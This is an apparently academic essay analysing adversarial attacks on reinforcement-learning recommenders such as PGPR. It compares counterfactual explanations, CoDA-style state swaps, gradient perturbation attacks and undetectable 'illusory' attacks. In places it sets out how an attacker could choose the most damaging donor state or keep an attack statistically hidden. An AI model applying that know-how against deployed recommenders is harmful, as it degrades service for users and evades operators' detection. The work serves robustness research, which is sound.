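Suppose a model of a shopper has three variables. T is her taste for hair care on a scale from 0 to 10, C is the number of hair products she clicked on last month, and R is the number of hair products among her next 20 recommendations. The equations are

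T = U_T,

C = 2T + U_C,

R = C + T + U_R,

where the three U terms are noise. Taste affects R directly as well as through clicks because, say, the shop also reads her reviews.

This shopper has a taste of 4, clicked on 10 hair products and gets 15 hair-product recommendations. Pearl's method takes three steps to calculate how many she would have got if she had clicked on only 6 products.

1. Abduction infers the noise from what happened. Here U_T = 4, U_C = 10 − 8 = 2 and U_R = 15 − 10 − 4 = 1. She clicked twice more than her taste predicts, perhaps because she was shopping for a friend.
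2. Action makes the change, written do(C = 6). The equation for C gives way to C = 6, which also removes the arrow from taste to clicks. Her taste stays at 4, because clicks do not cause taste in this model.
3. Prediction recomputes everything that depends on C and keeps the noise as it was. R = 6 + 4 + 1 = 11.

The counterfactual figure is 11 because it concerns this shopper, with her own taste and noise. Data about other shoppers would answer a different question. For example, a shopper with zero noise in C and R who clicked on 6 products has a weaker taste, of 3, and gets 9 recommendations.

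Setting her taste to 1 instead lowers her clicks to 2 + 2 = 4 and R to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Someone who overwrites only the stored taste and leaves the 10 clicks in place gets R = 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. This is still an intervention, do(T = 1, C = 10), but her clicks no longer follow from her taste. Any edit to an input is an intervention, so we learn little about an attack from the do notation alone. It matters more whether the attacker has worked out the consequences of the edit.

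Most attackers change some variables without recomputing the others that depend on them, according to Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) in *Where and How to Attack?*. Their example is a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. If an applicant with £15,000 of debt earns £45,000 instead of £30,000, the ratio falls from 50% to 33%, so an attack that raises the income and leaves the ratio alone describes an impossible applicant. Their own attack on classifiers follows Pearl's steps for computing a counterfactual. In its white-box form, it uses gradients to choose new values for some variables, then uses the causal model to recompute the variables that depend on them.

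This can decide whether an attack works at all, as their linear example shows. Translated into a shop's terms, salon visits cause an interest in hair care, and clicks are the sum of interest, the current discount and noise. The shop wants to estimate the interest, which it cannot see. If every coefficient and every noise variance is 1, the best linear estimate is

0.5 × visits + 0.5 × clicks − 0.5 × discount.

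A faked click raises the estimate by 0.5 although the shopper's interest has not changed. Raising a real discount by one unit leaves the estimate unchanged, because the larger discount lowers it by 0.5 and the extra click it brings in raises it by the same amount. Editing only the discount in the input lowers the estimate by 0.5, which makes the edit look like as good an attack as the faked click.

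Cai and colleagues derive a similar result for non-linear models. Intervening on an effect of the predicted variable breaks the relationship the classifier learned, but intervening on a variable that only shares an effect with the predicted variable does not. They rule out changes to the predicted variable and its causes, because those would also change the correct answer.

### Counterfactual explanations

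Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to give people a reason for an automated decision without describing the inside of the model. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have granted it at £45,000. Knowing this, the applicant can see what might change the outcome, and she can contest the decision if the bank has her income wrong.

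To find such a sentence, they look for altered data x′ that make

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model's score, y′ is the desired score and d is a distance. They increase the weight λ until the score is close enough to y′. For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k normally varies. Adding up absolute changes favours solutions that change only a few features.

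The choice of distance has a large effect on the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For a student with a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. The scaled distance left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

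Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this method uses no causal model. It treats the variables as independent and holds constant all those it does not change, so a higher income would leave the debt-to-income ratio at 50%. They consider accurate causal models difficult to build and unnecessary for explanations of this kind. Their position is reasonable for someone checking the bank's data, but these explanations do not predict what would happen if the applicant's income really rose.

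### Counterfactual data

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) uses "counterfactual" for extra training data. For example, when a robot's two arms are too far apart to touch, combining the left arm's movement from one recording with the right arm's movement from another makes a third recording that could have happened. A thousand recordings with the arms apart yield a million combinations.

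This is an easy case of Pearl's counterfactual. Neither arm affects the other, so the right arm's movement stays the same when the left arm's is replaced, and the equations aren't needed. The arms must be independent in both original recordings and in the combination. For example, two billiard balls that rolled freely in separate recordings may collide when their paths are combined.

For their recombination method, CoDA, Pitis and colleagues assume a known division of the state into parts and leave learned representations to future work. Wang and colleagues adapted their attack from CoDA. *MoCoDA* (2022) later extended CoDA with a learned model that predicts what follows from each new combination of parts.

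### Browne and Swift's argument

Wachter and colleagues noticed that their explanations resemble attacks. DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that alters a classifier's output, finds what they call "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, turn this observation into an argument:

1. A counterfactual explanation is an input x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ differs from the original output.
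2. An adversarial example, an input altered to make a model go wrong, solves the same problem. Researchers use different distances, but this does not change the nature of the method.
3. The two are therefore formally equivalent.
4. A counterfactual explanation nevertheless helps a person understand a decision, while an adversarial example is baffling.
5. Neither the distance function nor the realism of the altered input accounts for this difference.
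6. The difference must therefore lie in what the changed dimensions mean to a person. A loan applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel tells nobody why a picture shows a building.

Premise 5 replies to Wachter and colleagues, who had offered both explanations it rejects. They said that research on adversarial examples uses unsuitable distances, which mostly spread small changes over many variables instead of changing a few. Browne and Swift agree that an explanation should mention few variables, but they deny that this is enough. They cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel in an image was enough, in most cases, to make the network misclassify it as at least one other class. A one-pixel change is as sparse as possible, and a person can see it, yet it explains nothing. This seems to settle that sparsity alone is not enough.

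Wachter and colleagues' other explanation draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a counterfactual statement is true if its "then" clause is true in the closest possible world where its "if" clause is true. They suggest that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images and so do not come from a possible world. Browne and Swift answer that people make artificial images all the time, and that adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

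That reply is weaker because it shows that the altered image can exist, but not that it depicts a situation that could exist. A student could type a grade average of 8.4 into a real form, but no student could have that average. Realism in this stricter sense affects whether a counterfactual is useful, even when every feature has a clear meaning. Browne and Swift are right that meaning is necessary for an explanation, but their argument by elimination does not show that meaning is the only difference.

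The equivalence in premise 3 also covers only some attacks. FGSM takes a step of fixed size, even when a smaller step would change the output or when the fixed step does not change it. Of the perturbation attacks on PGPR, only JSMA and DeepFool are designed to solve the problem in premise 1, and both do so approximately. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) more carefully compare particular methods in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

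### Freiesleben's account

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, rejects the claim that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same objects. A perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For example, if a classifier of handwritten digits is right about every image that has a right answer, one can still start from a 3 and search for the closest image that it classifies differently. The search might return a 9 that looks rather like the 3, which is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier correctly labels it a 9.

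He builds the difference into his definitions:

- A counterfactual to x is an input that gets a different output from x and lies at least as close to x as any other such input.
- An adversarial to x is an input that gets a different output from x, lies within a distance ε of x, and gets a wrong output.

The model's decision on a counterfactual can thus be correct, and an adversarial example does not have to be the closest input to the original that changes the decision. Closeness matters for explanations because an unnecessary change looks like a cause. Suppose a higher income alone would get an applicant the loan. Changing both her income and her gender in the data would also get her the loan, but if she received this as an explanation, she would conclude that the bank had considered her gender.

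Freiesleben also explains why the same search gives useful advice about loans but errors on images. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest point with a different output is likely to be in a region where the classifier has seen no examples and is unreliable. Loan data have fewer dimensions and simpler dependencies between them, so the nearest point with a different output is more often one the model handles correctly.

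One objection to Browne and Swift is that people also attack models whose inputs have a clear meaning. For example, a loan applicant might get her loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which is a deception even though everybody knows what a pet is. Other researchers have also produced seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images without first naming features inside the network.

The pet example shows that attacks cannot be told apart from explanations by whether the changed feature is meaningful. It is still consistent with Browne and Swift's claim that an explanation needs meaningful dimensions, because "you would have got the loan if you had had two more pets" clearly explains a bad model's decision. Freiesleben better explains what makes something an attack, while Browne and Swift better explain what makes something an explanation.

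Freiesleben's definition needs an adjustment for recommenders, however, because it compares the output with the correct answer for the altered input. Suppose an attacker replaces our shopper's state with that of a man who has just bought a razor, and the policy recommends shaving foam. That is a good recommendation for the state the policy received, so the definition doesn't count it as an error. The definition also excludes vectors that describe no possible shopper, because they have no correct answer. It makes more sense to judge the recommendation by what the real shopper wants, as in the experiments on PGPR, which compare it with her held-back purchases.

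Freiesleben distinguishes the model from the real process it represents. A refused loan applicant may learn, correctly, that the bank's model would have accepted her with a higher salary. But by the time she earns it, she may be five years older, and the bank may refuse her because of her age. Similarly, an altered state can show how a policy responds to different numbers, but not how a shopper with different tastes would behave.

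### Coordinates without a meaning

Browne and Swift invent an example of an explanation based on the inside of a neural network. The network labels an image "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". This explains the label only because someone has discovered that the neuron responds to hubcaps. Researchers have found one neuron that responds to several kinds of sports ball, but another responds to cats, foxes and cars, and some respond to nothing a person can identify.

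The same problem arises for the embeddings in PGPR's state. The explanation "The shop showed you the hair oil because coordinate 37 was 0.12, and at 0.31 it would have shown you the hairbrush" would be useless to the shopper or to an engineer trying to work out whether someone had tampered with the state, even if it were true and the change were the smallest possible.

A better distance would help only a little. Dividing each change by the normal variation of its coordinate, as Wachter and colleagues do for grades, would show how unusual a jump of 40 is, but not what it means. Freiesleben doubts that distances between learned features solve the problem for images either, partly because one feature may respond to several unrelated things. Many adversarial images also look almost identical to the originals, so even a distance that matched human judgement would be small.

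PGPR's state can be interpreted in blocks of 100 numbers, each of which stands for one user, entity or relation. If an attacker replaces the whole block for the shampoo with the block for a razor, the change can be stated as a counterfactual, such as "if the path had come through the razor, the recommender would have moved on to shaving foam." If the attacker instead replaces an arbitrary 30 of the 100 numbers, the resulting vector may not represent any product.

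Pearl's method requires a causal model, but not coordinates that a person can read. Single coordinates are poor candidates for causes because training adjusts them together to produce good scores. The program that computes them is a better basis for a causal model because the operator has its exact code. To find out what PGPR would have recommended if the shopper had never bought the shampoo, the operator could delete the purchase, keep everyone else's data and the program's random numbers the same, retrain the embeddings and the policy, and run the search again. This would take a lot of computation, but each of Pearl's steps would have a clear meaning.

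A counterfactual in Pearl's sense is much easier to produce in a recommender that computes the state from recent clicks with a fixed formula. An attacker who fakes a click intervenes on the click history, and the recommender then computes the resulting state. Fake-click attacks are therefore closer to Pearl's counterfactual than direct edits to the state vector are.

### Which meaning can support the name

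Wang and colleagues start from Browne and Swift's finding that counterfactual explanations produce adversarial examples, and on that basis propose attacking a recommender with counterfactuals. They then introduce structural causal models and finally swap parts of states, as Pitis and colleagues do. But Browne and Swift's finding concerns explanations computed without a causal model, so it gives no reason to expect that a causal intervention will change a recommendation.

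The attack is also not a counterfactual explanation in Wachter and colleagues' sense, because it picks the donor state at random and neither searches for the smallest change nor checks that the recommendation changes. JSMA and DeepFool fit this sense better, but for them "counterfactual" means no more than "smallest adversarial change".

The procedure best fits the meaning "counterfactual data", and the preprint describes generating "counterfactual data samples". But recombined data are counterfactual only if the exchanged parts do not affect the remaining parts. If they do, the attacker has to recompute the remaining parts, as Cai and colleagues do. The journal version adds an independence test that relies on a structural causal model, but its method description gives only the general form of such a model, with no graph or equations for PGPR's state. Freiesleben considers true causal models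 extremely difficult to obtain and suspects they may be the wrong way to describe low-level features such as pixels. Cai and colleagues are more hopeful about recovering causal models from data.

An attack can be called counterfactual in a causal sense only under Pearl's meaning of the term. Recombination can qualify when the parts are independent, but for the swap on PGPR this independence remains an assumption.

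## Attacks that swap part of one state for part of another

The counterfactual attack on PGPR adapts Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CoDA), which Pitis and colleagues designed for training. Wang and colleagues exchange parts of states in a similar way to mislead a recommender, but they omit most of the checks that make the exchange causally valid.

### How CoDA recombines recordings

CoDA works on transitions, each of which records the state at one moment, the action, and the state at the next moment. A causal graph of the state's parts has an arrow from one part to another if changing the first could ever directly change the second's value at the next moment.

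A causal graph is nearly useless if it must show every effect that could ever occur. A robot's arms can collide, so such a graph needs arrows between them even if they are apart for most of the day. Pitis and colleagues therefore use local causal models, which cover only some states and actions and leave out arrows for effects that don't occur there. When the model covers only states and actions in which the arms are too far apart to touch, the robot's graph has two unconnected components, one for each arm.

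CoDA needs a mask to find the components. The mask is a table of zeros and ones that marks which parts of the current state and action affect which parts of the next state. In some experiments, it was enough to treat a gripper and a puck as independent when they were more than 10 cm apart. In others, Pitis and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next state and derived the mask from how much the network's prediction depended on each part of its input.

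CoDA then combines two recorded transitions:

1. It computes the mask of each transition and finds the independent components.
2. It picks a component that is independent in both.
3. It copies the first transition and overwrites that component with the values from the second, including the component's share of the action and of the next state.
4. It computes the mask of the new combination and discards the result if the component is no longer independent.

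In the billiards example, steps 2 and 4 rule out collisions in the original recordings and in the combination. But independence alone is not enough. Each component must also follow the same equations in both recordings and in the combination. Another example from Pitis and colleagues has two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within either room, the state of the floor does not vary with how a person moves, so floor and movement look independent. But movement recorded on the ice cannot be combined with the dry floor of the other room.

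If n recordings satisfy these conditions and each has m components, each component can come from any of the n recordings, which gives nᵐ combinations. For example, twenty recordings of four balls that never touch give 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations.

The extra examples helped most when real data were scarce. In a version of Pong with three parts (two paddles and a ball), an agent trained on 25,000 real transitions had an average success score of 13.2. Adding the same number of CoDA transitions raised it to 43.8. With 250,000 real transitions, the score rose only from 78.2 to 85.0. Five CoDA transitions for each real one worked slightly worse than three, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to the growing difference between the training data and what the agent encounters.

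### The attack line by line

The journal version of *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Recommender Systems* gives the attack as a short algorithm. The algorithm takes a structural causal model M, the current state sᵢ, and a donor state sⱼ that supplies the replacement values.

1. Find the part that is similar in the two states, s_same.
2. Remove s_same from the current state, which leaves the remainder sᵢᵣ.
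3. Remove it from the donor state too, which leaves sⱼᵣ.
4. Set sⱼᵣ to a random value and use M to recalculate sᵢᵣ. If sᵢᵣ stays close to its old value, treat the two remainders as independent.
5. If they are independent, swap them and return the altered current state.

Suppose each embedding in PGPR had 2 numbers instead of 100, so that a state had 8. A shopper's walk through the knowledge graph has reached the word "nourish" through a shampoo she bought. The donor state comes from another of her walks, which went through a hairbrush to its brand.

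| Part of the state | Current state | Donor state | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | shopper (0.2, 0.7) | shopper (0.2, 0.7) | shopper (0.2, 0.7) |
| Current entity | "nourish" (0.5, −0.1) | brand (−0.4, 0.3) | brand (−0.4, 0.3) |
| Previous entity | shampoo (0.6, 0.2) | hairbrush (0.1, −0.5) | hairbrush (0.1, −0.5) |
| Relation | "described by" (0.3, 0.3) | "produced by" (−0.2, 0.8) | "produced by" (−0.2, 0.8) |

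The states share the user's embedding, so the attack keeps it and swaps the other six numbers if they pass the test.

The last two columns are the same, as they will be whenever the shared values are identical. The current state consists of s_same and sᵢᵣ, and the donor state consists of s_same and sⱼᵣ, so replacing sᵢᵣ with sⱼᵣ produces the donor state. If the shared values are only similar, the result differs from the donor state by no more than the permitted tolerance. The algorithm as printed therefore gives the policy a different real state, or something very close to one. CoDA, by contrast, produces new combinations because the parts it leaves in place usually differ between the two recordings.

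Wang and colleagues describe swapping "locally independent subsets" of the two states, which could also mean swapping only some of the values that differ. That would produce new combinations, but the attacker would need a rule for choosing the subset, and the algorithm does not include one.

In the example, the agent is still at "nourish" and can only follow links from there, but the policy computes probabilities as if the agent were at the brand. PGPR's 250 outputs refer to positions in a list of links, and each entity has its own list. A high probability meant for the third link from the brand is therefore applied to the third link from "nourish", which may lead to a quite different product.

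The choice of donor state matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues say that the part they keep is critical because it contains information that identifies the user. That makes sense if both states belong to the same shopper, as in the table. If the donor state belongs to somebody else, the user embeddings differ, so the attack replaces the shopper's embedding along with the rest. Wang and colleagues call the donor a random state in their algorithm, but they mention information from "future states" when they discuss the results, which suggests later states of the same user or the same walk. They do not say which they used.

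### Two versions of the algorithm

The preprint's text describes a swap, but its printed algorithm doesn't perform one. The algorithm splits the current state and rebuilds it from the same pieces, without using the donor's remainder. Followed literally, it would return the original state, and the attack would do nothing. The algorithm also has no independence test.

The preprint's algorithm is probably a faulty description of working code. The code used in the experiments must have done something different, because Wang and colleagues' detector later recognised about nine in ten of the attacked recommendation paths.

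The journal received the manuscript on 26 November 2021, six days before the preprint appeared, and accepted it on 9 March 2022. The corrected swap and the independence test may therefore have been added during review. The results for the counterfactual attack did not change.

A test that rejected some donor states would normally change which swaps took place, and therefore the scores. There are three likely explanations for the identical scores: the original program already included the test but the preprint omitted it, the test rejected no donor states, or Wang and colleagues added the test to the description without repeating the experiment. The published papers don't show which is right, so the scores are weak evidence of how the attack performs with the test.

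### What the independence test checks

CoDA checks whether the swapped part is independent of the parts that stay, first in each recording and then in the combination. Wang and colleagues instead check whether the donor's remainder affects the current state's remainder. The altered state never contains both remainders, because the donor's replaces the current state's.

A correct causal model would approve nearly every donor state, which is consistent with the possibility that the test rejected nothing. PGPR calculates each user's state from that user's own embedding and walk, so changing another user's state has no effect on the shopper's. (The embeddings of all users come from joint training, but they are fixed by the time of the attack.) A later state from the shopper's own walk would also pass, because changing it cannot alter where the agent was before. An earlier state from the same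 walk could fail, because the agent's entity at one step becomes the previous entity at the next.

The missing check does little harm if the attack reproduces the donor state, because real states are already consistent. It becomes important under the other reading, in which the attacker swaps only some of the differing values. For example, an attacker might replace "nourish" with the brand but keep the shampoo and "described by". In the new state, the brand would be a word in the shampoo's reviews. CoDA's last step is meant to catch such inconsistent combinations.

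Step 4 also needs more causal knowledge than CoDA does. M must contain working equations to recalculate one piece from another, whereas CoDA requires only knowledge of which parts affect which. Wang and colleagues do not say where M comes from or how close the recalculated value has to be. A single random value is also a weak test, because two parts may affect each other only at certain values, like billiard balls that interact only when they meet. If the test fails, the algorithm still returns a counterfactual state, although no earlier line has created one. Anyone reproducing the attack would have to decide whether to leave the state alone or try another donor.

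An attacker may not need the test. CoDA has to be strict because a robot that trains on impossible movements learns false physics. An attacker wants a bad recommendation, and an impossible state may produce one just as well. Causal consistency would help only if it made the attack harder to notice, but the experiments do not compare consistent swaps with inconsistent ones.

### Embeddings as causal factors

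A designer can list the parts of CoDA's robots in advance. *MoCoDA*, a later paper from the same team, says that CoDA required completely disentangled causal mechanisms, and that finding the objects in a scene and learning which ones affect which were both open problems. An attack on PGPR would require someone to decide how to divide its 400-number state into parts.

Single coordinates are a poor choice of what to swap, because rotating all of PGPR's embeddings together keeps its scores but changes which coordinates two states share. For example, the embeddings (1, 2) and (1, −1) have the same first coordinate. Rotating both by about 53 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (1.4, 0.2), which have no coordinate in common. Their dot product is −1 before and after, so the score is the same. The recommendations also stay the same if the first layer of the policy network is adjusted for the rotation.

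Two copies of PGPR could therefore recommend the same products to everyone, yet the first step of the attack could find different "similar" parts in each. A real causal factor should not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Researchers are developing methods that learn separate factors for separate coordinates. A recommender trained that way might support such swaps, but PGPR's scoring rule does not encourage this separation.

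Swapping whole embeddings is more promising. Two states with the same user have matching user blocks, however the embeddings are rotated. PGPR's rules, as Xian and colleagues define them, also specify how the blocks change at each step. The user block stays the same, the current entity becomes the previous entity, and the link that the agent chooses provides the new relation and current entity. An operator could draw this causal graph without learning anything from data.

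The graph allows few swaps. The current entity, the previous entity and the relation have to describe a real link, so they must be swapped together. That leaves two parts that can be swapped separately, the user and the user's position in the graph. A CoDA-style swap could put a different user into the shopper's walk without changing the walk itself. Even this would often fail, because the walk began at the shopper and went through a shampoo she had bought, so the new user would need to have bought it too.

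Wang and colleagues do not say whether they compared coordinates or whole embeddings when searching for similar parts. If they compared coordinates, some of the matches were probably coincidences, and the causal language has little basis. If they compared whole embeddings, the causal language is easier to defend, but the attack amounts to giving the policy a different position or user.

### The effect on recommendations

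Wang and colleagues report the counterfactual attack only for the Beauty dataset:

| Measure (%) | No attack | Counterfactual attack | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 5.449 | 5.324 | 2.3% |
| Recall | 8.324 | 8.089 | 2.8% |
| Hit ratio | 14.401 | 14.077 | 2.2% |
| Precision | 1.707 | 1.658 | 2.9% |

The fall in hit ratio means that a net total of about 3 users in 1,000 lost their only correct recommendation. On the same dataset, the strongest perturbation attack lowered NDCG by more than 40% relative to either baseline. The higher baseline is probably the right one for the counterfactual attack, because all four measures fall by similar amounts relative to it, whereas NDCG rises by 14% relative to the lower one. The counterfactual run may therefore have covered all the users, not only the first 10,000.

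Even the 2% fall may not be due to the attack. The scores without an attack are those Xian and colleagues published, so they may come from a different trained copy of PGPR, and two copies could plausibly differ by 2% without any attack. Wang and colleagues give one figure for each measure and no range over repeated runs.

They suggest that the attack did little damage because the altered state "still falls in the original latent space", meaning the range of states that embeddings normally produce. This is almost certainly true if the swap reproduces the donor state, because the altered state is then a real state, like those the policy was trained on. The strongest perturbation attack, by contrast, may have moved one coordinate far outside its usual range.

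The explanation is less convincing if the attack makes new combinations, because pieces that each come from a real state can form a combination unlike anything in the training data. Pitis and colleagues warn that CoDA can produce such data and that a model trained only on real observations could perform much worse on it. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe counterfactuals as a way to obtain samples from a different distribution than the training data, which seems to conflict with their explanation of the result. They could have tested that explanation by measuring how far the swapped states were from the nearest real ones.

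A familiar state can still belong to the wrong user. If the policy receives the state of a man shopping for razors while recommending items to someone else, it should choose links that suit the man. PGPR still trims the links and ranks the final items for the real user, which limits the damage, but the perturbation attacks faced the same limits and did far more harm. Perhaps the policy has learned general patterns that suit many users, such as choosing some relations more often than others, and applies them in any realistic state. A large perturbation could disrupt those patterns too.

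The part of the state that the attack keeps may also matter. If it holds the most important information about the user, as Wang and colleagues say, the attack leaves unchanged what it would need to change to do serious harm. But when Xian and colleagues trained PGPR without the previous entity and the relation, NDCG fell by about 40%, so the policy clearly uses the blocks that a swap within one user's states replaces. One might have expected false values in those blocks to cause a drop of more than 2%.

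Replacing the whole state with a randomly chosen real one, without looking for shared parts or testing independence, would help separate these explanations. If NDCG also fell by about 2%, the causal steps would add nothing. Wang and colleagues do not report such a control.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have published another attack that swaps parts of a recommender's state vectors, although an attack under a different name would be easy to miss. The most similar attacks target other inputs. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020) also reuses real data. To promote a chosen item, its attacker adapts the profiles of real users of one service and adds them to another as fake users. *The Dark Side of Explanations* (2023) uses counterfactual examples to poison the data from which a recommender learns. In *Potent but Stealthy* and *Fairness Attacks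 on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker uses reinforcement learning but does not swap parts of states.

The swap attack's first author, Wang, later used altered states for training, which was CoDA's original purpose. *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides a state into essential and trivial components. Changing an essential component significantly changes the reward and the recommended items, while changing a trivial one has little effect. The paper's method, MACS, trains a second policy to replace only the trivial components, and the recommender then learns from both real and altered states.

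MACS uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much a change alters the distribution of rewards, so the components need not be known in advance. The second policy learns to keep this divergence small. An attacker could instead train a policy to make it as large as possible, which would direct the changes at the essential components. This would probably do more damage than swapping with a random donor, since it would select changes for their effect on the reward. Wang, Chen and colleagues propose MACS only as a way to improve recommendations.

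## How perturbation and counterfactual attacks differ

Perturbation and counterfactual attacks both give the policy a false state without changing the trained recommender, but the attacker produces that state differently in each. The table compares the two as Wang and colleagues describe them for PGPR.

| | Perturbation attack | Counterfactual attack |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the change | A distance from the true state | The values that real states take |
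| What selects the change | A gradient | A random donor state |
| Access the attacker needs | Reading and writing the state, plus the model's parameters | Reading and writing the state, plus a stock of other states and a causal model for the independence test |
| How far the state may move | As far as ε and the norm allow | As far as the donor state lies from the true one |
| Could the result have occurred naturally? | Almost never | Yes, if the swap reproduces the donor state; otherwise not necessarily |
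| What stays fixed | No particular part, although the l1 attack leaves all but one coordinate alone | The part that the two states share, which identifies the user |

Wang and colleagues classify their attacks as white-box, but the swap never uses the policy's parameters. An attacker who skips the independence test and replaces the whole state can copy one cached state over another without reading the numbers in either. An attack that uses so little knowledge would probably do less damage than one that uses the gradients.

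The embeddings in a PGPR state come from finite tables of users, entities and relations. The possible states are therefore separate points, and a gradient step would land on one only by chance.

The two attacks may also have moved the state by very different distances. Suppose every embedding had length 1 and unrelated embeddings were roughly perpendicular, as random vectors with 100 coordinates are. Replacing three of the four embeddings would then move the state by about √6, or 2.4. The l∞ attack at ε = 0.5 moves it by 10. The lengths of PGPR's embeddings in these experiments are unknown, but the swap could easily have been the smaller change.

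### Limiting a change and choosing it

An attacker must decide which false states to allow and which of those to use. Each decision has two main options, so there are four combinations.

| | Chosen at random | Chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Limited by distance | Random noise of a fixed size | FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool |
| Limited to realistic states | Swap with a random donor | Swap with the most damaging donor |

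Wang and colleagues tested distance-limited changes chosen to do harm and realistic swaps with randomly chosen donors. They did not test random noise or swaps with donors chosen to do harm. The two attacks differ both in how changes are limited and in how they are chosen, so the swap's small effect on NDCG, about 2%, may come from the random choice of donor rather than from the swap being counterfactual.

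Zhang and colleagues found that, on the simulated robot Aliengo, FGSM reduced the reward almost nine times as much as random noise at the same ε. FGSM chooses the direction of the noise, so this result from outside recommendation suggests that choosing the donor could also matter a great deal for swaps.

The limit may still explain part of the difference, since the policy has trained only on realistic states. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

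### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker computes a gradient step for the shampoo's embedding and rounds the result to the nearest real item. Let the shampoo be (0.6, 0.2) and a conditioner (0.9, 0.1), and let the gradient be positive in the first coordinate and negative in the second. An l∞ step with ε = 0.1 leads to (0.7, 0.1), which is 0.14 from the shampoo and 0.20 from the conditioner, so rounding returns the shampoo and the attack has no effect.

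With ε = 0.2, the step leads to (0.8, 0), which is closer to the conditioner. Rounding then puts the conditioner into the state and raises the first coordinate by 0.3 in total, which breaks the limit of 0.2. The attacker started with a perturbation guided by a gradient, but the result fits the definition of a counterfactual attack because the new values come from another real state.

Rounding one embedding does not make the whole state realistic for this shopper. If the conditioner's reviews contain the word "nourish", the state describes a real link in the graph. But she never bought the conditioner, so her walk could not have reached "nourish" through it in two hops.

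An attacker can also keep the swap and change only the choice of donor. For a recommender with a value function, the worst donor is the state sⱼ that minimises

Q(s, π(sⱼ)),

where s is the true state and π(sⱼ) is the recommendation that the policy makes when it receives the donor state. This requires no gradients. The attacker runs the policy on many donor states and scores each resulting recommendation in the true state. The attack is still counterfactual, but it now belongs with the changes chosen to do harm.

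Chosen donors may still have a severe effect when random donors have a small effect on average. Suppose one donor in a hundred ruins the recommendation and the others do nothing. A random swap then succeeds 1% of the time, but an attacker who tries 300 random donors has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one that works.

Always using the worst donor has a drawback for the attacker. Each false state is real, but the same few states may appear far too often. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit this kind of evidence instead of limiting distance. Their attacker minimises the victim's reward while keeping

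KL(P_normal ‖ P_attacked) ≤ ε.

P_normal is the distribution of the victim's observations and actions without the attack, and P_attacked is their distribution with it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. At ε = 0, no statistical test on these observations and actions can detect the attack better than guessing.

Their simplest example has two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The victim sees the starting state and chooses one of two actions, and the reward depends on both. An ordinary attack always shows the wrong state, which reduces the average reward from 1 to 0. But the victim now sees A two thirds of the time, and can notice the change over repeated episodes. An undetectable attack always shows B when the true state is A, and shows A half the time when the true state is B. The victim then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as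 usual, but its average reward falls to 1/6 rather than 0.

Deleting one click from a shopper's history can satisfy both limits at once. Suppose a recommender computes the state as the average, m, of the embeddings of n recent clicks. Deleting a click with embedding x moves the state by

(m − x)/(n − 1).

If x lies at a distance of 1 from the average, deleting it moves the state by about 0.05 in a history of 20 clicks and by 1 in a history of two. Under a limit of 0.1, the deletion from the longer history is a permitted perturbation. It is also realistic, because the recommender would compute exactly the same state for a shopper who had made only the other 19 clicks. It is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense if the rest of the original shopper's history would have been the same without the deleted click. The term "counterfactual" describes where the false state comes from but not how damaging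 it is, because the attacker can pick the click at random or search for the most harmful one.

### SHIFT

SHIFT is an attack that generates realistic states chosen to do harm. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on agents that receive images in games and driving simulators, not on a recommender.

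They begin their case against norm-limited attacks with the example of a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps, can change each pixel by up to 15/255 of the brightness range. The resulting noise is easy to see, but the pedestrian is still in the image. A defence that removes the noise recovers the pedestrian, and the car brakes. The strongest such defences use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little of it at a time.

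Sun and colleagues conclude that norm-limited attacks barely change the meaning of an image. They define meaning through the valid states, which are those that some policy could reach:

- An altered state is realistic if it lies within a fixed distance of a valid state.
- It changes the meaning if the valid state nearest to it is not the true one.
- It is history-aligned if the nearest valid state could follow from the last few states that the agent saw.
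- The observed states are trajectory-faithful if their distances from the true states, added up over the last few steps, stay below a limit.

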